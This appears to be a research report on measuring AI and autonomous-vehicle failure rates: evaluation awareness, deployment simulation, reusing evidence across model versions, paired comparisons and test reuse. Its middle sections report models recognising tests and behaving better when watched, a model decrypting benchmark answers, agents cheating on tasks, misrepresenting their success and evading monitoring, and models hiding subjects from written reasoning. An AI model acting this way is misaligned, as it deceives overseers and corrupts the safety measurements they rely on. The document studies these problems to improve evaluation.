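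Agents are harder to simulate because one run can include hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services outside the conversation. Testers can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, since it might cause the harm they are trying to predict. OpenAI had a second language model imitate the tools' responses and used a third to tell real runs from simulated ones. Without extra information for the imitator, the third model mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the imitator the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. The original run helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, which may be where new failures occur.

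### What evaluation awareness does to an estimate

Even a perfectly drawn sample gives the wrong rate if the system behaves differently during tests. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, does not cause this error by itself. Let $a$ be the probability that the model suspects a test when there is one, and $b$ the probability that it suspects one in ordinary use. In a simple model, it fails at rate $u$ when it is suspicious and at rate $v$ when it is not, in tests and in use alike. The error is then

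$$\theta_{\text{test}} - \theta_{\text{use}} = (a-b)(u-v).$$

The error is zero if the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test ($u = v$), even if it always recognises tests. It is also zero if suspicion changes the model's behaviour but is equally common in testing and in deployment.

With $a = 96\%$, $b = 5\%$, $u = 0.1\%$ and $v = 1\%$, the failure rate is 0.136% in the test and 0.955% in use, seven times as high. A million trials would give a 95% interval of 0.129% to 0.143%. More trials would narrow the interval further, but still around 0.136%, because they sample the same behaviour under test.

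### How often models recognise tests

OpenAI measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each finished run and judged whether it came from real use or a test. Monitors searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how the model is being overseen. The table gives the results for real use, deployment simulation and four kinds of conventional test.

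| Runs | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The first column shows how recognisable the runs are to a model asked to classify them. It does not show that GPT-5.2 noticed while working. The classifier mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real use often involved people informally testing the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

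Newer models more readily raise the possibility that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure does not measure how such suspicion affects the failure rate.

Testers can try to find out what lets a model recognise a test. In earlier work, AISI summarised tasks from its own staff's use of Claude Code, a coding agent, and ran them through its test environment. If a model recognises the test even when the task is real, the clue must be in the environment. If it recognises the test only when the task is invented, the tasks need to be more realistic.

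### Whether recognition changes behaviour

BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes individual runs in which the model worked out that it was taking this benchmark and decrypted the answers. A correct answer in those runs does not measure skill at searching the web.

Experiments that change only one thing are more informative about failure rates. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, and in some runs added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The blogger calls the result very tentative. It comes from one artificial environment,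 chosen because an earlier study had found the most telling change there.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes an experiment from the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. This made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more, as one would expect if awareness of being tested had been improving its behaviour. But the suppression may have changed more than the model's awareness, so the increase in misbehaviour is not a reliable estimate of the bias.

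Awareness can also make a system look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable production situations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. The failure rate therefore also depends on what the system believes the test is for, which the simple model above leaves out.

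Even if announcing a test has little or no effect, the measured rate can still be heavily biased when nearly every run already looks like a test, because an announcement can only change the runs in which the model wasn't already suspicious. In the numerical example, the announcement would lower the measured rate from 0.136% to 0.1%, a change of 0.036 percentage points, while the difference between test and use is 0.819 points.

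Developers seldom report how much evaluation awareness changes their results. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity during automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that awareness was connected to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card contains little or nothing about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot adjust the reported rates.

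Testers might try to avoid the problem by counting only the runs in which the model shows no suspicion of being tested, but this shrinks the sample. If 3,000 trials contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the model shows suspicion in 96% of those trials, only 120 remain and the bound rises to 2.5%. The remaining tasks may also be unrepresentative.

A model that does not mention suspecting a test in its written reasoning may still suspect one. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra could, without writing down any working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving a subject out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests do not measure how often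 models hide awareness of a test without being instructed to, but they make its absence from the written reasoning weaker evidence that the model was unaware.

### Evaluations built from production

A more promising approach is to make tests and ordinary use look alike, so that $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal. Deployment simulation does this for chatbots, since the classifier judged 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones to be tests. OpenAI also compared the resulting forecasts with the actual rates after release. Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, the two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For types of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's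 existing tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7.

These forecasts apply to the traffic that OpenAI sampled, which excluded business accounts, conversations with attachments and users who had not allowed the company to use their data. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with the public WildChat conversations, which outside evaluators can use, compared with 1.75 with recent OpenAI traffic.

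Similar average rates of awareness also do not guarantee similar behaviour in the conversations that matter most. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 gives the model an opportunity to do serious harm, and the model recognises every simulated version of these conversations as a test. This would raise its overall recognition rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, far too little to notice, but could hide all of its most serious failures.

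Evaluators can avoid simulation by counting failures in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions from a public dataset and from the research organisation Transluce's own work. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of the sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. If the sessions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for each rate would be about ±0.3 percentage points. The sessions are not a random sample of all coding agent use, and failures in real use can be counted only after people have started to rely on the agents.

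## Carrying a failure rate over to a new version

Every estimate so far applies to one fixed version of a system, but developers often update their systems. The pharmacy's chatbot gave no dangerous answers to 3,000 random questions, so the upper bound on its failure rate was 0.1%. If the developers then retrain this version, A, to produce version B, and B answers only 300 questions, also without a failure, the bound for B alone is 1%. The trials on A could lower this bound, but only if A's failure rate is evidence about B's, and those trials cannot show that it is.

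An assessor can discard the old version's trials, pool them with the new version's, or give them partial weight under a stated assumption about how the two versions are related.

### Discarding or pooling the old trials

Engineers call an argument from a record of past operation "proven in use". The international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts such a record only for an identical system under identical conditions. In template safety arguments for autonomous systems, written for Britain's defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) similarly require testers to use the same software version throughout. They acknowledge that frequent updates could make the necessary amount of testing infeasible. They think reusing data from earlier versions is probably infeasible for learned components, because nobody can explain the models well enough. An engineer who edits a conventional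 program can often argue that the edit affects only certain functions, but retraining a neural network can change its behaviour anywhere.

The opposite approach is to pool the chatbot's 3,000 old questions with the 300 new ones, which gives a bound of 0.09%. But if retraining had raised the failure rate to 0.5%, B would still have a 22% chance of answering all 300 new questions without a failure. The pooled bound would then be less than a fifth of the true rate.

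Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, suggest that the rule in IEC 61508 is too strict. They agree that after a change the old trials are no longer a sample of the new system's behaviour. But small changes rarely make a system much less reliable, so they consider the old record still relevant, though less so than before, and it is hard to decide how much less. Their argument concerns critical systems in general and may be weaker for neural networks, where a small change in training need not produce a small change in behaviour.

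A second reply is that safety may not depend entirely on the opaque component. Zhao and colleagues describe cars with a simple safety subsystem that can stop the vehicle. If the subsystem contains no machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods, and it stays the same when the rest of the car is retrained. However, its success rate depends on which mistakes it has to catch. A retrained car might make fewer mistakes, but ones the subsystem handles badly.

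An assessor can have some confidence that a model is no worse than the last one without being able to explain the model. Conservative Bayesian inference can convert that confidence into a number of trials.

### Conservative Bayesian inference for one version

When there are few or no failures, the result of ordinary Bayesian inference depends heavily on the shape of the prior, which assessors often choose for mathematical convenience. Conservative Bayesian inference, used earlier for the safety monitor's log, instead calculates confidence from the worst prior that fits the assessor's few stated beliefs.

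In 2020, Zhao and colleagues applied this to fatal crashes. Let $X$ be a car's unknown probability of a fatal crash per mile. The assessor states one main belief, that there is a probability $\theta$ that $X$ is at most some very low rate $\varepsilon$. This rate is called the engineering goal because the developers were aiming for it. The assessor wants to support a weaker claim, that $X$ is at most $p$, where $p$ is greater than $\varepsilon$.

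If the car has driven $n$ miles without a fatality, the worst prior has only two points. It puts probability $\theta$ at exactly $\varepsilon$, since that is the most dangerous car consistent with the assessor's belief. It puts the remaining $1-\theta$ just above $p$, because a car that barely misses the requirement is the hardest bad car to detect. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence that the car meets the requirement:

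$$c = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Zhao and colleagues set $p$ at the American human rate of $1.09\times10^{-8}$ deaths per mile and the engineering goal $\varepsilon$ at a hundredth of that. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the car meets the goal. A car at the goal has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a fatality, while one just above the human rate has a 47% chance. Multiplying these chances by the prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.893 and 0.047, so the assessor's confidence rises to 0.893/0.940, or 95%.

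Under the conservative method, an assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles. The RAND calculation, which uses no prior belief, requires 275 million. The conservative method requires fewer miles than the RAND calculation only if the assessor starts with more than about 50% confidence.

The saving comes from a strong prior belief. Before anyone has tested the car on public roads, one must already be 90% confident that it causes at most one death in 9.2 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this belief on simulations, verification of the safety subsystem, and the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. They acknowledge that how to justify such strong beliefs still needs research. The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however far the car drives.

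A single fatality sharply increases the number of miles required. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a rate below $10^{-15}$, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. After a fatality, the worst prior sets the good car's rate at this minimum instead of $\varepsilon$, which makes a death extremely unlikely if the car is good. Their formula then requires about 1.6 billion miles for 95% confidence in human-level safety, compared with 435 million under the classical method.

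The worst prior also depends on the claim being assessed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst prior for the claim that the system will handle its next $m$ demands without failing. This prior differs from the one above, even for the same evidence. Zhao and colleagues show that using the worst prior for one claim to assess another makes the result too optimistic.

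The formula also assumes that trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow the assessor to doubt this. If the assessor's initial confidence is too low, a long run of successes eventually reduces confidence in the system, because the successes can make it more likely that the system is unreliable but fails in rare clusters.

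### Adding a second version

For two versions, the assessor adds a belief that B's failure rate is no higher than A's, with probability $\varphi$. The 90% prior belief about the engineering goal now applies only to A. If A has driven $n_A$ miles and B has driven $n_B$, all without a fatality, the worst prior has three points:

| Case | Prior probability | A's rate | B's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions are good | $\theta+\varphi-1$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |
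| Both versions are bad | $1-\theta$ | just above $p$ | just above $p$ |
| A is nearly perfect and B is bad | $1-\varphi$ | $p_l$ | just above $p$ |

Here $p_l$ is the minimum possible rate of $10^{-15}$. The confidence that B meets the requirement is

$$c = \frac{(\theta+\varphi-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B}}{(\theta+\varphi-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B} + (1-\theta)(1-p)^{n_A+n_B} + (1-\varphi)(1-p_l)^{n_A}(1-p)^{n_B}}.$$

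If B is certainly no worse than A, the last term disappears and each mile on A counts as a mile on B. B then needs no testing after 69 million miles on A. With 99% confidence that B is no worse, B needs about 19 million miles of testing. With 80% confidence, the formula gives 177 million miles, while Zhao and colleagues give around 170 million. The table shows how the requirement changes with A's record.

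| Miles on A without a fatality | Miles B needs if certainly no worse | If 99% likely to be no worse | If 80% likely to be no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 million | 79 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | 0 | 19 million | 177 million |
| 358 million | 0 | 0 | 161 million |
| 10 billion | 0 | 0 | 258 million |
| 100 billion | 0 | 870 million | 1.2 billion |

In the last column, B needs more than twice as many miles as A did, even though the assessor thinks B is probably at least as safe. The assessor started with 90% confidence that A met the engineering goal, but believes only that B is 80% likely to be no worse than A. Together, these beliefs guarantee only 70% prior confidence that B meets the goal. An assessor who could justify 90% confidence in B without relying on A would need only 69 million miles. Zhao and colleagues advise comparing the two calculations, but warn against simply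 discarding what is known about A.

The last column also rises again after 358 million miles, so more success on A eventually makes B harder to approve. At first, A's clean record counts against the case in which both versions are bad. But a car at the engineering goal would cause about one death in 10 billion miles on average, so it has only a 34% chance of driving that far without one. A nearly perfect car would almost certainly do so. The record therefore shifts probability from the case in which both versions are good to the one in which A is nearly perfect and B is bad, which the assessor's beliefs allow.

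### When B is no worse whatever A's rate is

Salako and colleagues point out that "B is probably no worse than A" can be a claim about two ways of building systems or about two particular systems. Suppose a manufacturer replaces controller A with controller B, built to the same specification by better methods. Controllers built the new way are usually more reliable, but this particular A may have been unusually good, or this particular B unusually bad. Learning that A was excellent makes it less likely that B is as reliable.

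Suppose B is system A with an independent safety monitor added. If the monitor can only prevent failures, B fails only where A would also have failed, so B's failure rate is no higher than A's, whatever A's rate is. That assumption may not hold, because added safety equipment occasionally causes failures of its own.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, call the second kind "unconditional improvement". Under this assumption, the probability that B is no worse remains $\varphi$ for every possible value of A's failure rate. The worst prior can no longer put all the doubt about B in the case where A is nearly perfect, so success on A steadily increases confidence in B. They studied the case where $\varphi$ is greater than $\theta$, and where the assessor also has confidence $\theta$ that B meets the engineering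 goal. As A's record without failures grows without limit, the confidence in B approaches

$$c = \frac{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^{n_B}}{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^{n_B} + (1-\varphi)(1-p)^{n_B}}.$$

This is the one-version formula with $\varphi$ in place of $\theta$, so even an unlimited record on A can only raise the starting confidence in B to $\varphi$. With the same car figures, an assessor who is 93% sure of the improvement would need about 33 million miles on B to reach 95% confidence, while one who is 99% sure would need none.

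The assumption also removes another odd result of the earlier models, in which A's first success could lower confidence in B. The worst prior gave some probability to A always failing while B was safe. One success on A rules this case out, so its probability no longer counts towards B being safe.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) apply the weaker assumption to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so they assume 90% confidence that the car fails no more often in summer than in winter. They also assume 80% confidence, for each season, that its failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. They want to show that the summer rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

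With 200 summer scenarios and no failures, their confidence rises from 84.4% without winter evidence to 89.9% with 1,000 winter scenarios. They calculate that 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and that further winter scenarios add less and less. The published percentages may be slightly too high, because the one-version formula gives 82.7% after 200 summer scenarios with no winter evidence, and a worst case cannot be higher than that.

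In the example, the environment changes but the car's software stays the same; the researchers leave software updates to future work. Two seasons are easier to compare than two models, because weather and traffic records show how often difficult conditions arise. Even with those records, someone still has to judge whether a fall from 14% to 9% justifies 90% confidence.

### What could justify "no worse" for a retrained model

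*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, by Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, observes that manufacturers have long used the records of earlier systems to assess new mechanical ones. Software makes this harder. Salako and colleagues list several kinds of evidence that a change has not made a system worse, some of which apply to retraining better than others.

The argument for carrying over a failure rate is strongest when the new version only adds a monitor, because this limits where the new system can fail. For example, a developer might leave a chatbot's weights alone and add a filter that blocks dangerous answers. The developer still needs evidence that the filter does not cause failures of its own, such as blocking an urgent warning. A developer who retrains the weights cannot use this argument, since the new version may fail on questions that the old version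 answered safely.

Fixing known defects gives a weaker argument. Salako and colleagues would base $\varphi$ on how often fixes to similar systems have reduced reliability. Retraining on examples of past failures resembles a fix, but it can also change responses to unrelated inputs, so it may be closer to replacing A with a new system from an improved process. In that case the improvement is conditional, and an excellent record on A can eventually count against B.

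Tests under harsher conditions can also support a claim about ordinary use. Suppose a car fails in 1 in 1,000 night scenarios and 1 in 10,000 day scenarios. If night scenarios make up 20% of the test but only 10% of operation, the overall failure rate is 2.8 in 10,000 in the test and 1.9 in 10,000 in operation. This argument requires the failure rate within each kind of scenario to stay the same, and retraining may change it. The argument is therefore useful when a finished model moves to an easier setting, but it provides little evidence about whether the next model is as good.

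A developer could instead count how often earlier retraining made the system worse. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 300 updates, none of them harmful, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of updates are harmful. With only 20, the rate could still be as high as 14%, which supports a $\varphi$ of only 86%. The argument also assumes that the next update resembles the earlier ones, so a new architecture or training method would weaken it.

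Counting the harmful updates is also difficult. To classify an update, the developer has to know the failure rate before and after it. If failures are common enough to measure both rates, the developer has little need to borrow evidence from A. If they are too rare, the developer can only check whether more frequent events, such as near misses, became more common, but an updated model could have fewer near misses and more fatal crashes than the old one.

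More direct evidence comes from comparing the two versions. Bloomfield and colleagues expect regression tests after retraining to show that the new version performs as well as the old one. Zhao and colleagues mention simulator testing and safety constraints on training. For language models, ALE can use one batch of judged responses to estimate the failure rates before and after safety training, and running the same tests on both versions can show which failures are new. None of this evidence automatically gives a value for $\varphi$. Lowering $\varphi$ from 99% to 80% raises B's requirement from 19 million miles to 177 million, so assessors should report the result for several values.

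### Extending a trend

Software reliability growth models are another way to use old data. They fit a curve to the times of past failures and extend it to predict future ones. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues fitted such models to 51 months of data on disengagements of Waymo's cars, which occur when a human driver takes over from the software. They consider the forecasts useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe.

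The trend describes the average effect of past updates, and a single update can raise the failure rate even if earlier ones lowered it. Suppose four successive releases had 8, 4, 2 and 1 disengagements per 10,000 miles. A model that extends this trend predicts 0.5 for the fifth release. If a training mistake has raised the fifth release's rate to 4, the model will still predict 0.5 until new disengagements arrive. The forecast is least reliable just after an update, when the developer has to decide whether to release it.

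Disengagements are also a poor measure of safety. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the lowest rate any manufacturer achieved in California fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. This could be because the software improved, the cars drove on easier roads, or the drivers had come to trust them more. As a car improves, its driver may also become less alert and fail to take over when necessary. Simulations by Google and Waymo suggested that only about one in five manual disengagements prevented a collision.

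A growth model could still supply a prior belief for conservative Bayesian inference, but assessors would first have to show that its past predictions were reliable at the confidence level they need. For example, when the model gave 99% confidence that a failure rate was below some limit, the rate should have been below that limit about 99% of the time. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers have rarely checked growth models at such high levels of confidence.

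### What Waymo's pooled record says about its current software

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, publishes a driving record that spans many software versions. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
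|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The reductions are too large to be due to chance. Quartz reports other reservations from analysts and critics, who note that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, that there have been few of the most severe crashes, and that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes alone.

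All these rates combine every software and hardware release. Waymo explains that dividing the miles into smaller groups would make the comparison less precise, and that its aim is to measure the overall effect of its cars on safety. It uses a separate process before deployment to decide whether a new release is safe enough. Pooling is appropriate for measuring the overall effect because the pooled rate is the average over releases, weighted by how far each one drove, but that average can hide a bad release.

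The published percentages imply that Waymo's cars were in three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. Suppose all three had happened under one release that drove 5% of the miles. That release would have had 0.22 such crashes per million miles, about the same as human drivers, but the table would be the same. A new release would also have little effect on the pooled figures at first. If the latest release had driven 10 million miles with twice the usual rate of injury crashes, the pooled rate would have risen only from 0.67 to about 0.69 per million miles.

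Recent miles are more informative about recent software. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported results for more than 220 million miles driven through the end of March. Subtracting these from the newer totals leaves about 50 million miles driven between April and June, with roughly 28 injury crashes. That is about 0.55 per million miles (95% interval roughly 0.4 to 0.8), which shows no sign of deterioration. Both totals work out to three crashes with a serious injury or death, so the newer miles appear to have added none. This gives an upper bound of 0.06 per million miles, still well below the human rate. These figures are approximate because they come from rounded percentages, and Waymo leaves a crash out of the most serious category until it has the police report. Three months of driving may also include several software releases.

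Waymo's cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week. If a new release ran on the whole fleet, Waymo would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash, or three to four weeks of driving, to show with 95% confidence that the release causes fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Showing that it is no worse than Waymo's own pooled record would take about 270 million miles without a serious crash, or well over a year. If Waymo first tried the release on a tenth of its fleet, it would expect only about one injury crash every four weeks at the usual rate, so a moderate increase in that rate could easily go unnoticed.

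The pooled record is evidence about the process that produces the releases. Waymo describes the data as a check, after deployment, on the methods it uses to approve new software. If software approved by those methods has repeatedly been much safer than human drivers, an assessor has reason to start with high confidence in the next release. In the one-version formula, this would justify a higher $\theta$ for the new release. The assessor would use the old miles only to set that prior, without counting them again as trials of the new software.

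## Running the same tests on successive versions

After an update, the old results may no longer apply, but developers can run the new version on the old test cases. Comparing two versions case by case is more precise than comparing them on separate samples. However, developers learn something about the test each time they see a result, and a version built with that knowledge may do better on the test than in use.

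### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Suppose a hospital runs two versions of a classifier on the same 10,000 randomly chosen scans. The old version fails on 30 scans and the new one on 20. Both counts include the 15 scans on which both versions fail.

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 9,965 | 5 | 9,970 |
| Old version fails | 15 | 15 | 30 |
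| Total | 9,980 | 20 | 10,000 |

Only the 20 scans on which one version passed and the other failed help to show which is better. If the versions were equally reliable, either would be equally likely to be the one that failed on each of these scans, as in 20 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of 5 or fewer heads is 21,700/1,048,576, or 2.1%. Doubling this to allow for a difference in either direction gives a p-value of about 0.04. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. If the 30 and 20 failures had come from separate samples of 10,000 scans, the p-value would be about 0.20.

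Pairing helps because a scan that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other, so an unlucky draw of hard scans affects both. Here the estimated difference between versions has a standard error of 0.045 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for separate samples. Separate samples would need 25,000 scans each to reach the same precision. The shared scans should be a random sample, since a set chosen for the old version's weaknesses would favour the new version.

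Pairing can also reduce the number of labels needed. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) points out that only the cases on which the two versions give different answers need labels. Where the answers match, both versions are right or both are wrong, so those cases don't affect the difference in failure rates. If two versions differ on 500 of a million unlabelled scans, the new version's failure rate on those million scans can be at most 0.05 percentage points higher than the old one's. This method rarely works for chatbots, because two versions word almost every response differently.

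### Cases that went from pass to fail

A lower total can hide new failures. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that flip this way, which is 5/10,000, or 0.05%, for the hospital. The change in the failure rate is the negative flip rate minus the share of cases that went from fail to pass:

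$$\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}} = 0.05\% - 0.15\% = -0.10\%.$$

If the two versions had failed on entirely different scans, the totals would still be 30 and 20, but all 20 of the new version's failures would be new. New failures can do more harm than old ones because users have adapted to the old version. Radiologists may double-check the kinds of scan it often misread, and trust it on the rest. The new failures may also be more serious, for example if the new version fixes 15 false alarms but misses 5 tumours that the old one caught.

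*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also divides the negative flip rate by the new version's error rate. The result, 5/20 or 25% here, is the share of the new version's errors that keeping the old version would have avoided.

A useful report gives the whole two-by-two table and describes each pass-to-fail case, including its severity and the group of patients affected. It should also give an interval for the flip rate. For 5 cases in 10,000, the interval is 0.016% to 0.12%. With no such cases, the 95% upper bound would still be 0.03%. These results can also support a prior belief that the new version is no worse.

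With language models, some changes between pass and fail are due to chance. If 100 of 10,000 prompts each fail half the time and the rest never fail, about 25 prompts will pass on the first run and fail on the second, even when both runs use the same version. Testers should therefore run the old version twice to see how many results change without an update.

### How many versions one test can support

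The p-value of 0.04 is valid only if the developers built the new version without using the test results. If they had trained it on the old version's 30 failures, it might pass those scans without being any better on others.

Even pass-or-fail results reveal something about the test. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a developer submits 101 programs that answer at random. The developer learns only whether each program got more than half right. They reverse the answers of those that did not, then take the majority answer to each question across all 101 programs. The majority answers are right on about 60% of the test questions, but only 50% of new ones.

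The union bound limits this effect. It states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. A version with a failure rate above $p$ has at most a $(1-p)^n$ chance of passing $n$ trials without a failure. If the developers could submit any of $M$ possible versions, the chance that any unsafe one passes is at most $M(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

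$$n = \frac{\ln(M/0.05)}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3.0 + \ln M}{p}.$$

For one version, $\ln M = 0$ and the formula reduces to the rule of three. For 20 versions fixed in advance, $\ln M$ adds about 3 to the 3 already in the rule, which doubles the number of trials.

If the developers choose each version after learning whether the last one passed, there are more possible versions: one first version, two second versions (one for each result), four third versions, and so on up to $2^{19}$ twentieth versions. The total is $2^{20}-1$, whose natural logarithm is 13.9, so the test needs about 5.6 times (16.9/3.0) as many trials as it would for one version. The argument works because the tree of possible versions exists before anyone draws the test cases.

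| Versions tested against a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| One version | 2,995 |
| 20 versions fixed in advance | 5,989 |
| Up to 20 versions, replacing the test after the first pass | 5,989 |
| 20 versions, each chosen after a pass-or-fail answer | 16,851 |
| 20 versions, each chosen after seeing the number of failures | about 238,000 |
| 20 versions, with a fresh test for each | 119,780 in total |

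The third row requires no more trials than the second because every earlier answer must have been "fail", which leaves only one possible version at each step. The fifth row requires the most because a count has many possible values, and drawing a fresh test for each version would take fewer trials. The figures all allow for the worst possible developer, so the actual error will usually be smaller.

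Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) state the general rule in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If the test results so far amount to $k$ bits of information, the union bound has to cover at most $2^k$ possibilities for the next version. For a failure-rate limit of 1 in 1,000, each extra bit requires about 693 more trials. If developers see which individual cases failed, there are too many possibilities for the bound to be useful.

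The union bound applies to paired comparisons too. If the developers fix 20 versions in advance and want to report the best as better than the old one, they need a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) describes less conservative corrections for medical algorithms. They use the same tree of answers, but when a version passes, its share of the permitted 5% error goes to later versions. In the paper's experiments, more of the acceptable updates passed with these corrections than with existing methods, and the corrections still protected against overfitting to the test.

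### The ease.ml/ci system

Software teams often use continuous integration, in which a program automatically tests every change to the code. The ease.ml/ci system does this for machine learning models and keeps track of how often the team has used each test set:

1. The people responsible for testing write a condition, such as "the new version is at least 2 percentage points more accurate than the old one". They also set the error tolerance, the reliability, the number of versions and whether developers will see the results.
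2. The system calculates how many test cases this requires, and the testers supply them.
3. When developers submit a model, the system calculates a confidence interval for the quantity in the condition. The model passes if the whole interval meets the condition and fails if none of it does. If only part of it does, the outcome depends on whether the testers chose to avoid false passes or false failures.
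4. The system tells the developers whether the model passed, or emails the result to someone else.
5. After the planned number of versions, the system asks for a new test set, and the developers can use the old one for development. In a third mode, it also asks for a new set as soon as a model passes.

The system uses the same counts of possible versions as above. Measuring accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability takes about 46,000 labels for one model, 63,000 for 32 models without feedback and 157,000 for 32 with feedback. With feedback, comparing each new model with the old one to the same tolerance would take 642,000 labels. If at most 10% of the answers change between versions, a sharper inequality reduces this to 67,000 cases, and people have to label only the cases where the answers differ.

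Renggli and colleagues replayed the development of eight successive models from a competition to classify emotions in messages. The standard calculation required 44,268 labels, but their method could check two of their three conditions to within 2 percentage points using the 5,509 available. Under all three conditions, the seventh model stayed in use rather than the eighth, consistent with the models' accuracy on the test data.

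A tolerance of one percentage point is far too coarse for a failure rate of 0.1%. For rare failures, testers can keep the system's workflow but calculate the sample size from the zero-failure formula. The system also does not detect changes in the operational profile.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, gives developers numerical answers but limits what they can learn from them:

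1. Divide the cases at random into a training set, which developers can use freely, and a holdout set, which they never see.
2. When developers ask for a version's failure rate, calculate it on both sets.
3. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, return the training rate. The developers learn only that it is about right.
4. If they differ by more, return the holdout rate with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
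5. When the budget runs out, stop answering and draw a new holdout set.

With a threshold of 2 percentage points, the reported failure rate would usually be 5% for a version that fails on 5% of training cases and 5.6% of holdout cases. For a version that fails on 1% of training cases and 6% of holdout cases, the reported rate might be 6.3%.

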